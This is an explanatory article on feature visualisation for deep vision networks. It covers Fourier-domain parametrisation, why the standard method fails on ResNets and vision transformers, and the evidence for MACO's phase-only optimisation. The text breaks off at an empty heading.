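# Phase-only and magnitude-constrained feature visualisation for deep vision networks

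## What is feature visualisation, and why is it done in the frequency domain?

Feature visualisation is a technique for studying what a neural network has learned to detect in images. A researcher picks one part of a trained network, and a computer synthesises an image that strongly activates that part. An image full of stripes suggests that the part detects stripes, and an image of snouts and fur suggests that it detects something to do with dogs. The technique belongs to interpretability research, which tries to explain how neural networks work in terms people can understand. It complements attribution methods, which mark the regions of an existing image that mattered most to the network's output.

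Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, credit Erhan and colleagues with the basic idea, in 2009. Its usual modern form comes from two articles in the online journal Distill. In the first, *Feature Visualization*, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) applied it to GoogLeNet, an image classifier trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures. Google Research's announcement, also titled *Feature Visualization* (2017), describes the visualisations as progressing through the network's layers from edges to textures, then patterns, then parts of objects. In the second, *Differentiable Image Parameterizations*, Mordvintsev and colleagues (2018) generalised the choice of numbers from which the computer builds the image. These numbers usually describe the image by its frequencies instead of its pixels. Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023),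 in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, also used frequencies but held half of the numbers fixed, a method they call MACO.

### Gradient ascent on an image

Training a network means adjusting its internal weights until its outputs fit a set of images. Feature visualisation freezes the weights and adjusts the image. Write f(x) for the activation of the chosen part when the network receives image x. The network is differentiable, so a computer can calculate the gradient ∂f/∂x, which gives, for every pixel value, how much f would rise if that value rose slightly. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 such values. Each step of gradient ascent moves all of them a little way in the direction that raises f:

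x ← x + η · ∂f(x)/∂x

Here η is the learning rate, which sets the step size. The process usually starts from random noise. Zhu and Cangelosi ran it for 1,000 steps, and Olah and colleagues for 2,560. It finds a local maximum, so a better image may exist elsewhere, and images from runs with different starting noise differ in layout.

A simpler approach would be to search a collection of photographs for those that activate the chosen part most. Olah and colleagues prefer optimisation mainly because a photograph contains many things, and only some of them cause the activation. A synthetic image starts with none of these things, so whatever appears in it is more likely to be a cause. However, each run gives only one extreme example. In GoogLeNet, a single optimised image suggested that a certain neuron detected the tops of dogs' heads. When they optimised several images together, with a reward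 for differing from one another, some of the images had no eyes, and fur texture looked like the better description. Photographs from the dataset broadly supported this, including one of a spoon with the colour and texture of dog fur.

### What the optimiser can maximise

The target is the part of the network whose activation the optimiser raises. A convolutional network such as GoogLeNet slides small filters across the image and across the maps that earlier filters produced. The output of one filter over all positions is a channel, and its output at a single position is a neuron. Maximising a channel tends to fill the whole picture with copies of one pattern, because the channel has neurons that respond to every region of the image. Maximising a single neuron concentrates the effect on one area.

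At the end of a classifier stand the logits, the raw scores for each class before the network turns them into probabilities. The conversion, called softmax, divides the exponential of one class's score by the sum over all classes:

p_k = exp(s_k) / Σ_j exp(s_j)

An optimiser can therefore raise the probability of "ladybird" by lowering the scores of the other classes, without drawing a ladybird. Olah and colleagues got better-looking images by optimising logits instead. They gave this standard explanation, but left open the possibility that softmax is harder to optimise through.

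Some neurons respond to an odd mixture of things, such as one in GoogLeNet that produced cats, foxes and cars. Such cases led Olah and colleagues to doubt that single neurons are the right units of analysis, so they also visualised directions. A layer's activations can be treated as a point in a space with one axis per neuron, and a direction in that space is a weighted combination of neurons. The optimiser raises the activation along that direction. In their experience, random directions often gave interpretable images, though less often than individual neurons did. Fel and colleagues used the software library Xplique, whose documentation page *Feature Visualization* lists neurons, channels, whole layers and directions as targets, which the user can combine with positive or negative weights.

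### Why pixels give noise

Gradient ascent on raw pixels raises the activation, but the image becomes unreadable because it fills with high-frequency patterns, which change sharply from one pixel to the next. Olah and colleagues found that carefully tuning the learning rate did not help. Longer runs revealed some of what the neuron detects, but noise still obscured it.

They admit that they do not fully understand the cause. Part of it seems to lie in strided convolution and pooling, two common operations that shrink a layer's maps by skipping positions or summarising small blocks of them. Calculating the gradient backwards through these operations gives some pixels systematically more of it than their neighbours, which produces a checkerboard pattern. Zhu and Cangelosi stress a second cause, which is that networks are generally sensitive to small high-frequency changes. The same sensitivity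 makes adversarial examples possible. These are images altered too slightly for a person to notice, but enough to make a network choose the wrong class. Attackers can find such alterations by gradient ascent too, so it is not surprising that an unconstrained search for a strongly activating image produces something similar.

Researchers have tried several ways to reduce the noise in these images. Blurring the image at each step or penalising differences between neighbouring pixels suppresses noise, but also real edges. Another method uses a second network, trained to generate realistic pictures, to produce the image. The results look like photographs, but it is hard to tell which details come from the network under study and which from the generator. The standard method is milder and changes the variables that the optimiser adjusts.

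### Images as sums of waves

The two-dimensional discrete Fourier transform rewrites an image as a sum of waves. Each wave is a set of parallel light and dark bands that covers the whole image. It has an orientation and a spatial frequency, which is the number of bands that fit into a given distance. Low-frequency waves carry broad gradations, such as a bright sky above dark ground, while high-frequency waves carry fine detail, including edges, hair and pixel noise. The inverse transform adds the waves together and recovers the original pixels exactly.

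For an image x that is W pixels wide and H pixels high, the coefficient for the wave with horizontal frequency u and vertical frequency v is

F(x)[u, v] = Σ_m Σ_n x[m, n] · exp(−2πi(um/W + vn/H))

where m and n run over the columns and rows. (A colour image has one such transform for each colour.) The coefficient is a complex number, z = a + ib, because two numbers are needed to describe a wave of known frequency and orientation. In polar form the same coefficient is

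z = r · exp(iφ)

where r = √(a² + b²) is the magnitude and φ, the angle of the point (a, b), is the phase. The coefficient 3 + 4i, for example, has magnitude 5 and a phase of about 53 degrees. The magnitude sets how strong the wave is, and the phase sets where its crests lie. Together with its mirror-image partner at (−u, −v), the coefficient adds to the picture a wave proportional to r · cos(2π(um/W + vn/H) + φ). Raising r deepens the contrast between the bands, and changing φ slides them sideways.

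The magnitudes in natural images fall roughly in inverse proportion to frequency, so waves twice as fine are about half as strong. On a plot with logarithmic axes, this gives a straight line with a slope of −1. *Visual adaptation and the amplitude spectra of radiological images* traces the rule to several studies. The earliest of these is Field (1987), *Relations between the statistics of natural images and the response properties of cortical cells*, which considered pictures of trees, rocks and bushes. A common interpretation, which *A toolbox for calculating quantitative image properties in aesthetics research* repeats, is that natural scenes have similar structure at every scale, so zooming in or out changes little.

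Individual scenes depart a long way from the average. *Photoreceptor-specific scene statistics reveal melanopic structure in natural environments* gives two examples, measured in the signal that reaches melanopsin, a light-sensitive pigment in the retina. Both scenes followed a power law fairly closely, but their slopes were −0.20 and −1.74. Doubling the frequency reduces the magnitude by about 13 per cent in the first scene and about 70 per cent in the second.

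### The standard Fourier method

The parametrisation is the set of numbers that the optimiser changes and from which the computer calculates the image. Mordvintsev and colleagues point out that these numbers need not be pixel values. Any set of numbers will do if the calculation that turns them into an image is differentiable, because the gradient can then pass back through it.

In the standard Fourier method the parameters are the coefficients of the waves. Fel and colleagues write the method as

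x = F⁻¹(z ⊙ w)

Here z is the array of complex numbers that the optimiser changes, w is a fixed array of positive scaling factors, ⊙ means multiplication entry by entry, and F⁻¹ is the inverse Fourier transform. The scaling factors are usually proportional to one divided by the frequency, so they are large for low frequencies and small for high ones. *Optimization Visualization* (ryanholbrook, 2021), a short program adapted from the software of Olah and colleagues, uses this scaling with a cap at the lowest frequencies to avoid dividing by zero. Lucent, a version of that software for the PyTorch programming framework, uses the same inverse proportion by default.

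In an image 128 pixels wide, the lowest frequency along a row is one cycle in 128 pixels and the highest is one cycle in two, so the lowest gets a scaling factor 64 times as large. Olah and colleagues used Adam, an optimiser that gives every parameter steps of broadly similar size, so a typical step changes the broadest wave about 64 times as much as the finest. With plain gradient ascent the ratio would be 64 squared, or 4,096, because the scaling factor multiplies both the gradient and the resulting step. Broad shapes therefore form early, while fine detail has to build up over many steps in a consistent direction.

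This w matches the spectrum of natural images. Dividing a typical photograph's Fourier coefficients by w makes them about equal in size at all frequencies, and the Fourier transform also removes the strong correlation between neighbouring pixels. Optimisers generally work better on variables that are uncorrelated and similar in scale. Colours need separate treatment because a pixel's red, green and blue values tend to rise and fall together. Olah and colleagues measured that correlation in the training images and removed it with a further linear transformation. Common implementations finally squeeze the pixel values into the permitted range.

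All the scaling factors are above zero, so the method excludes no pattern of frequencies. An optimiser can still build up a strong high-frequency wave if the gradient keeps pointing towards it. Olah and colleagues could not settle whether the scaling only speeds up the search or also steers it towards better images. Their runs kept improving as they increased the number of steps exponentially, which suggests slow progress towards a distant maximum. But when they switched off every other safeguard, the scaling still seemed to reduce the noise. Mordvintsev and colleagues describe a possible mechanism, in which an optimiser starting from noise can reach many local maxima and a new parametrisation changes which of them it is likely to reach.

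In a tutorial for Lucid, the software that Olah and colleagues released with their article, the activation score for one GoogLeNet channel after 512 steps was 809 with pixels and 1,191 with Fourier coefficients and uncorrelated colours. The higher score fits the view that the new parametrisation makes optimisation easier, but these are single runs, and both the spatial and colour representations changed.

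### Augmentations

The standard method also relies on augmentations, random changes that the program makes to the image at each step before the network receives it. The image then has to activate the target on average over all these changes. With τ for a random change drawn from a set T, the optimiser looks for

z* = arg max_z E_τ∼T [ f(τ(F⁻¹(z ⊙ w))) ]

where E denotes the average. A shift by one pixel shows why this helps against noise. It moves a wave with a period of two pixels by half a cycle, so that its light and dark bands trade places, while it moves a wave with a period of 128 pixels by less than 1 per cent of a cycle. If a fine pattern activates the target only in one exact alignment with the pixel grid, random shifts cancel its advantage. Rotation and rescaling do the same for patterns that depend on an exact angle or size, which is why one kind of augmentation was not enough.

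Published counts of the transformations differ. Fel and colleagues say the 2017 method needed at least a dozen to work on VGG, an older convolutional network, and their comparisons use a set of ten from Lucid. The 2017 article lists six steps: padding the image by 16 pixels, shifting it by up to 16 pixels, scaling it by up to 5 per cent, rotating it by up to 5 degrees, shifting it again by up to 8 pixels, and cropping away the padding. Four of the six are random. The larger counts probably reflect later practice, since Fel and colleagues describe it as common knowledge that deeper networks need more and stronger transformations.

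Augmentations lower the activation reached by the optimiser. In the Lucid tutorial, another GoogLeNet channel scored 2,420 without augmentation, 1,853 with slight shifts, and 1,196 with padding, shifts, scaling and rotation together. These are again single runs. A readable image therefore scores lower on the optimiser's objective than a noisy one.

### ResNets and vision transformers

Two families of network have largely replaced GoogLeNet and VGG as test cases. One is the ResNet, or residual network, a convolutional network built from many blocks. Each block has a skip connection that adds the block's input to its output. These connections let the gradient pass easily through many layers, so designers can make the network very deep. A widely used version, ResNet50V2, has about 25.6 million weights.

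A vision transformer (ViT) cuts the image into square patches, turns each patch into a list of numbers called a token, and passes the tokens through attention layers, where every token can take in information from every other. One version, ViT-B/16, has about 86 million weights. Its layers do not slide filters, so it has no channels in the convolutional sense. Zhu and Cangelosi instead take one position in the token's list, combine its values over all tokens, and treat the result as a channel. They report recognisable ladybirds and butterflies from both ResNet50V2 and ViT-B/16 with a close variant of the standard Fourier method. Fel and colleagues, however, report that the standard method fails on such networks however many augmentations they add.

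## Why does the standard Fourier method fail on large ResNets and vision transformers?

Fel and colleagues trace the failure to an excess of high frequencies, which they measured on a vision transformer. They used the standard Fourier method to make ten images for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, with every image maximising the logit of its class. They then took the Fourier transform of each image, kept the magnitudes, and averaged them at every frequency:

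S[u, v] = (1/10,000) · Σ_i |F(x_i)[u, v]|

They calculated the same average over the ImageNet training photographs and found that the synthetic images had much more of their energy in the high frequencies. They did not see this difference with VGG or with LeNet, a small early convolutional network.

Averaging Fourier magnitudes is a sensible way to look for noise because magnitudes are never negative and so cannot cancel. The average shows how much fine detail a typical image contains. Averaging the images themselves would cancel out fine patterns whose crests are in different places.

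The published spectra cover only the transformer. For ResNets, the evidence is how the images look and that they score lower than MACO's. Unreadable images may also have problems other than excess high frequencies.

Fel and colleagues conjecture that the problem "may come from" the scaling of low frequencies, which no longer works when a network is too deep, so that high frequencies eventually get through. They report no experiment that varies the depth or the scaling while keeping everything else the same.

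### Why the scaling is only a preference

In the standard method, x = F⁻¹(z ⊙ w), the scaling w is roughly 1/f for a wave of frequency f. If one step changes a coefficient of z by s, the corresponding wave in the image changes by s/f, so a wave at 100 cycles per image changes by a hundredth as much as a wave at 1 cycle per image. But after 100 such steps in the same direction, the 100-cycle wave has changed as much as the 1-cycle wave did in one step, and the 2017 recipe runs for 2,560 steps.

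If every coefficient moved steadily in one direction, the broad wave would stay 100 times as strong as the fine wave, and the image would have roughly the spectrum of a photograph. That ratio shrinks if the gradient for the broad wave starts to change direction, which could happen once the broad shapes are in place and changing them no longer helps much. Suppose, for illustration, that the broad wave's coefficient moves up or down at random for all 2,560 steps. It typically ends up about √2,560, or 51, steps from where it started. A fine wave's steps are 1/100 as large, so if it moves steadily, it changes by 2,560/100, or about 26, of the broad wave's steps. The ratio is then only 2 to 1. Adam makes this easier because it takes nearly full-sized steps even when a steady gradient is weak.

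There are also many more fine waves than broad ones. In a 224 × 224 pixel image, about 630 coefficients have a frequency within half a cycle of 100, but only 8 are within half a cycle of 1. If the optimiser changes all of them equally and their crests fall in random places, the fine group alters the image's contrast about a tenth as much as the broad group does, rather than a hundredth as much.

Since no scaling factor is zero, every image x, even one full of noise, has an exact set of parameters, z = F(x)/w. The optimiser therefore has the same images available as it does with pixels, so the best solutions are also the same, as *Feature Visualization* points out.

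A total variation penalty penalises differences between neighbouring pixels. For a wave of a given strength, the penalty rises in proportion to the frequency, so it is about 100 times as large at 100 cycles as at 1 cycle. It applies at every step while the wave is in the image, and the optimiser removes the wave if it does not raise the activation enough. By contrast, the scaling in the standard method slows the growth of fine waves but never shrinks them.

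The conjecture is therefore plausible. It still needs a reason why newer networks would produce stronger or steadier high-frequency gradients than VGG does.

### High-frequency gradients in convolutional networks

Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2023), in *Saliency Strikes Back*, looked for the source of high frequencies in the gradient. They were studying attribution, but many attribution methods use the same gradient ∂f/∂x that drives feature visualisation. They followed the gradient backwards through ResNet50V2 and measured its spectrum at each layer. Checkerboard patterns appeared where the network shrinks its feature maps. An untrained network with random weights produced similar patterns, so training was not the cause. When they replaced max-pooling and strided convolutions with average pooling, the high frequencies became much weaker, although some remained.

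This happens because of how these operations pass the gradient back. Max-pooling over a two-by-two block keeps only the largest of the four values, so in the backward pass the position that held it receives the whole gradient g and the other three receive zero. Average pooling gives each position g/4. The isolated spikes from max-pooling contain much more high-frequency energy than the flat blocks from average pooling.

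Strided convolution has a related effect. A filter three positions wide that moves two positions at a time (a stride of two) covers every other position twice and the positions in between once. In two dimensions, some positions receive gradient from four placements of the filter, and others from two or one. In VGG16, Muzellec and colleagues found that max-pooling added less high-frequency content with a stride of one than with a stride of two. Raising the stride from two to four made little further difference.

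The network's output does respond to very small changes along these patterns, so they are not errors in the calculation. But they may matter little for most changes to an image. Muzellec and colleagues used the gradient to predict how the output would change when they altered the input slightly. The predictions were almost as accurate after they filtered the high frequencies out of the gradient, and much better than predictions from a shuffled gradient or random noise. They concluded that the high-frequency part is uninformative. However, an optimiser follows the gradient rather than an arbitrary direction, so it keeps adding the patterns for which the high-frequency part does matter.

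Pooling and striding cannot be the whole explanation. Muzellec and colleagues found strong high frequencies in VGG16's gradient after every max-pooling step, yet the finished visualisations of VGG showed no excess. They also found that the layers between pooling steps smoothed the gradient again in a trained VGG16 but left its spectrum roughly unchanged in ResNet50V2. This might explain the difference, because more of the high-frequency gradient could then reach the image in a ResNet. Skip connections might be responsible, since they pass the gradient back without filtering it. This explanation is an inference, because the study examined attribution maps, not synthetic images.

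The number of weights is a poor explanation. VGG16 has about 138 million, more than ResNet50V2 and ViT-B/16 put together.

### High-frequency gradients in vision transformers

A standard vision transformer has no pooling between its layers, but dividing the image into patches might also create patterns in the gradient. ViT-B/16 applies the same weights to each 16×16-pixel patch, which is equivalent to a convolution with a 16-pixel-wide filter that moves 16 pixels at a time. Every pixel belongs to exactly one patch, so the uneven coverage described above does not arise. However, nothing in this step makes the gradient continuous across patch borders. Similar patterns can also recur from patch to patch because all patches share the same weights. In an image 224 pixels wide, a pattern that repeats once per patch has a frequency of 14 cycles per image, and sharp seams between patches add waves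 at 28, 42 and higher multiples of 14.

Zhu and Cangelosi saw something similar in adversarial examples. They altered photographs of a ladybird, a monarch butterfly and a pineapple until the network assigned them to a chosen wrong class. The alterations for ViT-B/16 showed a distinct grid, which was absent or less regular for ResNet50V2. Zhu and Cangelosi suggest that dividing the image into patches may cause the grid. The comparison is not quite even, because they allowed each pixel to change five times as much for the transformer as for the ResNet.

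However, Muzellec and colleagues describe the gradients of transformers as smoother than those of convolutional networks. They also found that filtering out high frequencies improved attribution less for a ViT than for a ResNet50, where it raised the faithfulness score of the simplest gradient-based method from 0.18 to 0.28. This score measures how well an attribution map picks out the pixels that affect the prediction. They suggest that a different phenomenon may occur in transformers. The pooling explanation therefore applies least to transformers, the only kind of network with a published spectrum showing the excess.

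In *What do Vision Transformers Learn?*, Ghiasi, Kazemi and colleagues (2022) removed high frequencies from ImageNet test photographs. ResNets lost much of their accuracy, while ViTs lost less. ViTs apparently need fine detail less than ResNets do to recognise objects, yet their visualisations contain too much of it. These findings are compatible because the accuracy test measures what a network relies on in photographs, while an optimiser can find fine patterns that no photograph contains.

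### Readable images without a fixed magnitude

Fel and colleagues claim that frequency penalties and augmentations in general, and not just the standard method, still fail on large modern networks such as ResNet50V2 and ViT. Their own tests give only limited support for the statement that no number of augmentations is enough. On FlexiViT, a transformer that can work with patches of different sizes, they compared the standard method with and without its usual augmentations. Removing the augmentations raised the average logit from 3.22 to 12.4 and moved the images further away from photographs of the same class on both measures of realism. Augmentations therefore still had a considerable effect on this transformer, and a test with only two settings does not show what a larger or different set would do.

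Ghiasi and colleagues had already reported readable visualisations from 38 transformer models. Their method starts from random noise and adjusts the image for 400 steps with a total variation penalty. At each step it makes eight copies of the image, shifts each by up to 32 pixels, changes its colours at random, and adds random noise to every pixel. The amount of noise decreases as the optimisation goes on. This noise probably helps to suppress fine patterns, because it is equally strong at all frequencies and so hides weak high-frequency waves more easily than strong low-frequency ones.

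The choice of target also mattered. Each block of a transformer contains an attention layer followed by a feed-forward layer, which processes every token separately. In ViT-B/16, the feed-forward layer expands each token from 768 numbers to 3,072 and then reduces it to 768 again. Ghiasi and colleagues maximised one of the 3,072 numbers, summed over all patches, and got recognisable textures and objects. They also applied the same method to the queries, keys and values, which are the lists of numbers that an attention layer uses to decide what information to pass between tokens, but high-frequency patterns dominated those images. They suspect that the network packs too many concepts into 768 numbers for a single number to stand for anything recognisable.

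This contrast suggests that the architecture alone does not cause the noise. The gradient from either kind of target passes back through the same patches and early layers to reach the image, so noise caused only by the architecture should have affected both. The results for feed-forward features also do not directly contradict the spectrum that Fel and colleagues measured, which came from class logits. But an earlier paper by Ghiasi and other colleagues had extended class visualisation to ViTs with some of the same techniques.

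Ghiasi and colleagues judged their images by eye but also checked them against photographs. One image for a feature in the fifth layer looked like gravel. The ImageNet photograph that strongly activated the feature showed a lizard on a pebbly road, and a map of the activation covered the pebbles but not the lizard, so the visualisation matched the right part of the photograph. Such examples make it unlikely that the readable images were merely a product of the penalty and the noise, but they do not show how often the method succeeds.

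For ResNets, the main counter-example is CLIP, a family of models that OpenAI trained to match images with their captions. Two years before MACO appeared, Goh, Cammarata and colleagues (2021) studied the image networks of these models in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, concentrating on RN50-x4, a ResNet-50 scaled up about four times. OpenAI's announcement of the work, *Multimodal neurons*, describes many of the classical interpretability techniques as directly applicable to CLIP. OpenAI found most neurons in RN50-x4 readily interpretable using feature visualisation together with photographs that activate each neuron. This does not show how well the researchers would have understood the neurons from synthetic images alone.

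According to *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), which introduced CLIP, the model's ResNets also differ from the standard design by using blur pooling, which averages neighbouring values before the network discards positions. Muzellec and colleagues found that this kind of averaging weakens the high frequencies in the gradient, so CLIP may be easier to visualise than an ordinary ResNet of the same size. Even so, Goh and colleagues found it challenging to make feature visualisation work on the largest CLIP models, and they did not know why.

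The 2025 study by Zhu and Cangelosi is the closest to a direct test, because it used the ordinary ResNet50V2 and ViT-B/16, maximised logits, and optimised Fourier coefficients without fixing their magnitudes. The images showed recognisable pineapples, ladybirds and butterflies. Those from ResNet50V2 had sharp outlines, while those from ViT-B/16 were more abstract and diffuse, without clear boundaries.

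The reason their method worked is less clear. Zhu and Cangelosi credit the frequency representation with suppressing noise, but their published algorithm contains no scaling factors and uses plain gradient ascent. Optimising the Fourier coefficients is then equivalent to optimising the pixels with a different learning rate, because the Fourier transform alone weights all frequencies equally. The readable images must therefore have come from the augmentations, the starting point, or some detail of the software that the published algorithm omits. They inspected images from only a few classes and measured no spectra, so the images could still contain more high-frequency energy than photographs.

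### How general is the failure?

The 2017 recipe does fail on the networks that Fel and colleagues tested, but not every method without a fixed magnitude fails. With a penalty and strong noise, researchers have obtained readable images from many vision transformers, at least for feed-forward features, and from one enlarged ResNet whose pooling probably made the task easier. There is less evidence that such methods work for class logits on ordinary ResNets and ViTs. It consists mainly of a few images from a method whose published description is incomplete.

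Readability is also a weak test of a visualisation method. In all the successful cases, the researchers themselves decided what their images showed. When Fel and colleagues asked other people to predict a network's responses, images from the standard method did not significantly improve the predictions compared with having no images.

There is more agreement that optimisation gets harder in larger models. Zhu and Cangelosi report this, especially for large ViTs, and Goh and colleagues found the same with CLIP. These comparisons do not identify the cause, because depth, training data and architecture change along with size. The cause may well differ between the two families, with downsampling and skip connections contributing in ResNets, and patches and crowded internal representations in transformers.

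## Why should phase be enough, and what does a fixed magnitude rule out?

MACO prevents the build-up of high frequencies by fixing the magnitude of every wave at its average over natural photographs, so the optimiser can change only the phases. Fel and colleagues justify this by claiming that people recognise objects mainly by phase, not magnitude. The evidence for this goes back to signal-processing research from around 1980, and it has exceptions. It also mostly concerns human viewers, whereas feature visualisation needs images that activate a network.

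### Swapping the phases of two pictures

Oppenheim and Lim (1981), in *The Importance of Phase in Signals*, took the Fourier transforms of two photographs, swapped their magnitudes, and turned the results back into pictures. Each new picture looked like the photograph that had supplied its phases.

They also took a single photograph and discarded either its phases or its magnitudes. When they kept the magnitudes and set every phase to zero, nothing recognisable remained. In an earlier paper, Oppenheim, Lim and colleagues (1979) describe such a picture as a small bright spot on a dark background, which makes sense because all the waves have a crest at the same point. When they kept the phases and set every magnitude to the same value, the outlines survived under a layer of noise. Equal magnitudes make fine waves much stronger than they are in a photograph, so the result resembles the output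 of an edge-enhancing filter. *On the role of spatial phase and phase correlation* makes the same comparison.

Oppenheim and Lim also combined the photograph's phases with magnitudes averaged over five unrelated pictures, and found that the result looked somewhat more natural than the version with equal magnitudes. MACO applies the same constraint, but it averages over a much larger collection and searches for the phases instead of copying them from a photograph.

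Swaps between two recorded sentences gave similar results. In crystal structures calculated from X-ray measurements, the atoms also appeared at the positions implied by the phases, even when the magnitudes came from a different crystal.

Phase can be enough partly because it records position. Moving a picture sideways changes the phases but leaves every magnitude unchanged. Edges also depend on phase. A row of sharp-edged stripes is the sum of a broad wave, a wave three times as fine and a third as strong, another five times as fine and a fifth as strong, and so on. The edges appear where all these waves cross zero together. Shifting each wave by a random amount destroys the edges without changing any magnitude.

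Part of the effect is arithmetic and would occur even with images of random noise. Suppose that photographs A and B have the same average spectrum and unrelated phases, that their coefficients vary around the average as they would in random noise, and that a hybrid combines A's magnitudes with B's phases. Each frequency adds |A| · |B|, which is never negative, to the hybrid's correlation with B. It adds |A|² · cos(φ_B − φ_A), which is negative as often as positive, to the correlation with A. The expected correlation is therefore about π/4, or 0.79, with B and about zero with A. Oppenheim and Lim report a similar figure from Kermisch's analysis of phase-only holograms, in which the original object accounted for about 78 per cent of the light in the reconstruction.

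Oppenheim and Lim judged their pictures by eye. They also describe signals for which phase is not enough. All signals whose phases are zero have the same phase-only version, a single spike. The phase-only version of a steady vowel loses the resonances that identify it, which are peaks in the magnitude. Oppenheim and Lim propose that a phase-only version stays intelligible when the magnitude varies smoothly with frequency, as it does for many photographs.

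Research on human vision is not unanimous about the dominance of phase either. Fel and colleagues cite several works in support of it, but one of these, by Guyader and colleagues (2004), describes rapid scene categorisation in its title as "an amplitude-based process" (amplitude is another word for magnitude).

### Recovering a signal from its phases

There is also a mathematical case for phase. Hayes, Lim and Oppenheim (1980), in *Signal Reconstruction from Phase*, proved that under broad conditions the phases determine a signal completely, except for its overall strength. Their theorem concerns a sequence of N numbers, such as a row of pixels, treated as the coefficients of a polynomial:

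X(z) = Σ_n x[n] · z^(−n)

The zeros of the sequence are the values of z for which X(z) = 0. If no zero lies on the unit circle and no two zeros are reciprocals of each other, the phases fix the sequence up to a positive factor. The phases at N − 1 different frequencies between zero and the highest frequency are enough.

The proof starts with two such sequences, x and y, that have the same phases. Multiplying the transform of x by the complex conjugate of the transform of y cancels the phases and leaves a real number at every frequency. A sequence with a real transform is symmetric, so its zeros come in reciprocal pairs. Since neither x nor y contains such a pair, each pair must combine a zero of x with the reciprocal of a zero of y. The two sequences therefore have the same zeros, so one is a multiple of the other. The condition on reciprocals is necessary because a symmetric component can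 leave the phase unchanged, and then no method could recover that component from the phase.

Hayes and colleagues extended the result to pictures by rearranging the pixels into one long sequence, and reconstructed a 12 by 12 pixel picture that looked identical to the original. Oppenheim and Lim later did the same for a 128 by 128 pixel picture. Their program started with equal magnitudes, then repeatedly imposed the known phases and set everything outside the known frame of the picture to zero. After 50 rounds, they could see no difference from the original. Hayes and colleagues could show recovery from magnitudes alone only under conditions that few signals of practical interest meet, although they thought these might be relaxed.

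This theorem does not apply directly to MACO, because it needs phases at more frequencies than MACO uses. Both reconstructions of pictures first surrounded the picture with zeros or used an equivalent device, which gives a finer set of frequencies. Without these extra frequencies, different signals can have the same phases. For example, the four-point transforms of (1, 0, 0, 0) and (2, 0.5, 0, 0.5) are (1, 1, 1, 1) and (3, 2, 1, 2). All these values are positive, so both signals have phase zero at every frequency, although neither is a multiple of the other. If four zeros are added to the end of each signal, the eight-point transform distinguishes them, because the second signal then has a phase of about −19 degrees at the lowest nonzero frequency.

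MACO's transform is the same size as the image, and at that size the phases hold only about half of the image's information. The average magnitudes supply the rest. The case for MACO therefore depends more on the experiments, in which people could recognise a picture with a borrowed magnitude, than on the theorem.

### Small patches

The dominance of phase depends on transforming the whole image at once. Morgan, Ross and Hayes (1991), in *The relative importance of local phase and local amplitude*, divided natural images into patches, transformed each patch separately, and swapped the phases and magnitudes between images. The hybrid looked like the image that supplied the phases when the patches were large, but like the one that supplied the magnitudes when they were small enough. They found that the average brightness of the patches did not fully explain this, and that blurring the images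 beforehand made the magnitudes dominate even more.

In the extreme case of a one-pixel patch, the transform is just the pixel's brightness, which is all magnitude, so swapping magnitudes swaps the entire picture. For larger patches, Morgan and colleagues distinguish the position of each patch, which already shows roughly where things are, from the texture inside it, which depends mainly on magnitude. A transform of the whole picture has no patches to mark position, so phase has to encode it.

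This is consistent with MACO's approach, because MACO fixes the magnitudes of the whole image, not of each patch. The optimiser can change the phases to concentrate the energy of the fine waves in one corner and leave another corner smooth. The local magnitudes that matter for texture therefore remain adjustable, within a fixed total for each frequency. MACO also feeds the network random crops of the image, whose spectra the constraint does not fix.

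Blur also affects local and global phase differently. A Gaussian blur weakens high-frequency waves without shifting them, so the image's global phase stays the same. But *Local Phase Coherence and the Perception of Blur* (Wang and Simoncelli, 2003) argues that disrupted local phase matters more to perceived blur than the loss of high-frequency energy.

### Phase inside image classifiers

All these results concern pictures and the people looking at them. *The Importance of Phase in Neural Representations* (Yıldırım, 2026), a preprint from June, applied the swap to the hidden layers of four image classifiers. Two were standard networks, ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16. The other two process their internal features in the frequency domain. GFNet uses real numbers for these features, and PRISM2D, Yıldırım's own design, uses complex numbers.

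The experiment used 2,488 pairs of photographs from different classes, out of 100 possible classes. For photographs A and B, Yıldırım stopped the network at a chosen layer and replaced the activations h_A with

h = |h_A| · φ(h_B)

where φ is the phase of B's activations. The network then completed its calculation, and Yıldırım recorded whether it predicted the class of A or of B.

The meaning of φ varied between networks. PRISM2D's activations are complex numbers, so they already have a phase. For real-valued activations, Yıldırım used either a Fourier transform across the layer's spatial grid or the sign of each activation, which is the real-number equivalent of phase. The table gives the results near the end of each network. It also includes a second test in which each image kept its own phases or signs but took on the average magnitudes of its batch.

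| Network | Weights | Normal accuracy | Predictions following the phase or sign donor | Accuracy with average magnitudes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM2D | about 7 million | about 78% | 76% | near 78% |
| GFNet | about 7 million | about 78% | 75% | near 78% |
| ResNet-50 | about 25 million | near 93% | 88% | near chance (1%) |
| ViT-B/16 | about 86 million | near 93% | 91% | above 90% |

Randomising the phases instead reduced accuracy to about 2 per cent. ResNet-50 was the exception in the test with average magnitudes. It applies a ReLU at the end of each block, which sets negative values to zero. This leaves no negative signs to swap, so the magnitudes carry the information. The 88 per cent in the table comes from swapping signs just before the ReLU.

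Yıldırım concludes that the identity of an image depends on phase in all four networks, though they express it in different ways. As with the photographs, we would expect some of this effect from arithmetic alone. If the activations for A and B were random numbers with a bell-shaped distribution, a hybrid with A's magnitudes and B's signs would have an expected correlation of 2/π, or 0.64, with B and zero with A. Yıldırım acknowledges that the swap itself makes the hybrid similar to B, measures a similarity of 0.7 to 0.8, and gives more weight to the change in the predicted class. But the last step of a classifier usually compares the activations with a fixed direction for each class, so a hybrid much nearer to B would tend to receive B's class anyway. The test with average magnitudes is less open to this objection because it uses nothing from a particular second image.

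The result most relevant to MACO is Yıldırım's control on raw pixels, which swapped the phases of the photographs themselves, as Oppenheim and Lim had done. The networks' prediction moved to the phase donor only about 14 per cent of the time, whereas people recognise the phase donor in such hybrids. Yıldırım also cites Chen and colleagues (2021), who found that convolutional networks rely on magnitude more than people do.

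The pixel control does not show that MACO must fail. Its magnitudes came from a single other photograph and may reflect that photograph's peculiarities, whereas MACO uses an average. MACO also does not need the network to recognise a given set of phases, because the optimiser searches for phases that the network responds to. The result does weaken any argument that networks respond to phase because people do. The findings from hidden layers cannot replace that argument, because the sign of an activation is a different quantity from the phase of a wave in an image.

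### What the fixed magnitude determines

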